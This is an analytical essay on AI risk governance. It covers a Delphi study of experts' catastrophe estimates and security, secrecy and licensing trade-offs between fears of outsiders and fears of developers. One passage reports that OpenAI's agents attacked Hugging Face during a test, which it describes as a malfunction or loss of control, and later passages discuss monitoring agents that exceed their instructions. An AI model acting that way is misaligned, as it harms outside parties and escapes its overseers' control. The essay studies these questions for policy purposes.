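*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares these dangers directly in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which were held between September and November 2025. For each risk over the next five years, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

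| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |

The experts seem to have thought a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks somewhat more likely than one from competition. But they rated only risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, and a different panel might have given a different average. The intervals show roughly how much the averages could vary between panels, and all three include every value from 15.1% to 21.6%.

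Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is better to estimate the difference directly. The gap between weapons and competition is 4.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points, judging by the published intervals and assuming the two averages are independent. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points in the same direction to 3 points in the opposite direction. The study therefore doesn't establish which danger the experts considered greater, or that they considered the two equal.

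The categories also don't match the two sides of the debate. They come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, where "competitive dynamics" includes races between states as well as developers, so an expert who feared only a race between the American and Chinese governments would have rated it highly. Hoover Institution's *AI and Global Security* (2026) describes both kinds of race as barely controlled. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes a criminal's use of an American company's chatbot, where the company's safeguards also matter. The scores for competition and power centralization therefore can't be added up to give a total for developer risk.

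The last column assumes that companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers did not specify the efforts, so experts may have imagined different policies. The experts expected the chance of catastrophe to fall by more than half for competition and by about 40% for the other two risks. The researchers suggest that some risks fell further because they started higher, but competition started lowest of these three. The experts may have thought competition easier to control than criminals or the distribution of power.

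The intervals also don't account for errors the whole panel shared. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Their judgments about responsibility are more useful here because they depend less on forecasting. The experts agreed that developers of general-purpose AI bear a high or primary responsibility for most risks, including malicious use, and they rated governments and regulators about as highly. The researchers defined responsibility partly as the ability to act, so these ratings don't show that developers are to blame for what criminals do.

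### How a developer's choices expose the public to outsiders

The experts' answer makes sense because most misuse requires both an attacker and a weakness in the developer's defences. Suppose 2,000 people a year try to get help with a serious attack from a company's model, and its safeguards fail once in every 10,000 attempts. On average, one person will succeed every five years. If the company hurries a release and the failure rate rises to one in 1,000, two people will succeed every year, a tenfold increase with no change in the number of attackers.

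The police could also reduce the danger by stopping half of the attackers. This kind of harm requires both attackers and flaws in the model's safeguards, so it is misleading to divide the risk into a share from criminals and a share from the company. A government should compare how much each remedy reduces the risk and what it costs.

The risk of theft also depends partly on the developer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that building a large model takes many teams, so many people have access to its weights. It describes a dedicated team that monitors who uses this access and looks for ways to reduce it. The company's decisions about access determine how many employees could hand over the weights if a foreign intelligence service approached them.

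Both sides could cite the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, although it fits neither account perfectly. No criminal or foreign state directed the agents, and nobody had stolen the model, so the attack was not an external threat to OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which would make the attack a malfunction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would probably call it a loss of control, the one threat on their list that involves no human enemy. Someone who treats developers as a source of risk would care most about OpenAI's choice of test and its slow response to early warnings.

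The attack was an external threat from Hugging Face's point of view. People who worry about theft of model weights can also see it as a preview, because a thief could use a stolen model to carry out such an attack on purpose. But better protection against theft would not have prevented this one. OpenAI needed to isolate its tests and monitor its agents, and Hugging Face needed good defences whoever the attacker was.

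### Where the two views conflict

The two sides often want similar safeguards on a model but disagree about the company that operates it.

| Question | People who worry mainly about outsiders tend to want | People who worry mainly about developers tend to want |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Few people with access to weights and methods | Access for evaluators, regulators and whistleblowers |
| Number of developers | A few well-guarded companies | Enough companies that none can dominate, but without a race |
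| Open weights | Tight limits on dangerous models | Open models as a check on large companies, or limits on hasty releases |
| Speed | A safe lead over rival states | A pace that leaves time for testing |
| Authority | Security agencies working with trusted companies | Independent regulators, courts and legislatures |

Neither side is unanimous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear rival states but reject a bid for dominance. Among people who worry about developers, those who fear monopoly often welcome open-weight models, while those who fear that developers will move too fast point out that a company can never recall a model after releasing its weights. RAND says that once a model is public, guarding any particular copy has no value.

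Protecting a developer's secrets can weaken the outside scrutiny that would keep the developer honest. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on securing model weights to the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. Weights can stay on a few secure servers, but know-how is also in documents, conversations and people's memories. Its central principle is compartmentalisation, letting each person know only part of the whole. At the highest of its five security levels, a company might have to restrict researchers' travel and communication, and might need the government's help.

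Suppose 1,000 employees know about a secret project and act independently. Each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and a 1% chance of reporting serious misconduct if it happens. The chance of a leak that year is then 63%, and somebody would almost certainly report the misconduct. If only 50 people know, the chance of a leak falls to 5%, but the chance that anyone reports misconduct falls to 39%. A rule against talking to outsiders would reduce both figures further, unless it made an exception for regulators.

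The conflict is easier to resolve for weights than for methods. According to RAND, most people who use a model don't need to read its weights, so a company can let evaluators question the model through a system that prevents copying. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a company trained its model responsibly may have to see the secret methods. A government could vet such evaluators and require them to work on the company's premises. Anthropic's arrangement with METR does some of this, though it usually excludes the design of the models. Vetting would also shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

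*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing scheme that would require developers to get government approval before training a frontier model and again later. Approval just before release would come too late to prevent theft, because a spy can take the weights as soon as training ends. The paper argues that licensing could also relieve harmful pressure between developers.

If only three companies could meet the licensing conditions, criminals would have fewer models to try and spies would have fewer targets. In the race model described earlier, fewer teams would often take fewer risks, so some people who distrust developers might approve. But customers and the government would then depend on three companies. Revoking one licence would shut down a third of the industry. Each company could use this to resist punishment, so the policy that curbed misuse would also make developers harder to control.

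Careful design could reduce this problem. A government could base the requirement on how dangerous a model is, without limiting the number of licences, and exempt smaller developers until they built a comparably dangerous model. It could also pay for secure computing centres that several companies could share. Licence conditions could cover internal use and the powers of executives as well as defences against theft. Some concentration would probably remain, because protection against a determined state is expensive.

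### Measures that serve both views

Compulsory security standards would help against both spies and careless companies. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) includes cyber, personnel and physical security among the controls that regulators might require. Companies may underinvest in security, as they may in other precautions. RAND adds that when a company's responsibilities go beyond its own finances, the public shouldn't have to rely on one security team's private view of the threats.

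Preventing theft can also keep a race from becoming more dangerous. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could erase a developer's lead, which might be years long. In the race model with an enmity of 1, a theft that cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the risk of disaster from 70% to 90%.

Developers could require two people from separate departments to approve before anyone copies model weights or removes safeguards. The rule would hinder a bribed engineer. It would also hinder a chief executive if the company's leaders had no power to suspend it. Outside inspectors would have to check that the second person could safely refuse.

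Developers could also monitor their agents for attacks on other people's systems and warn victims immediately. This monitoring can catch both customers who use agents to commit crimes and agents that exceed their instructions. In either case, the victim needs the warning before anyone has established who was at fault.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rival states to have some view into one another's data centres, so that a government doesn't attack a project it has misunderstood. Inspectors could use similar access to check whether companies were keeping an agreement to slow down. These checks would also weaken the excuse that a rival must be racing in secret. Inspectors would need to measure how much computing power a project was using without gaining enough access to steal the model's weights.
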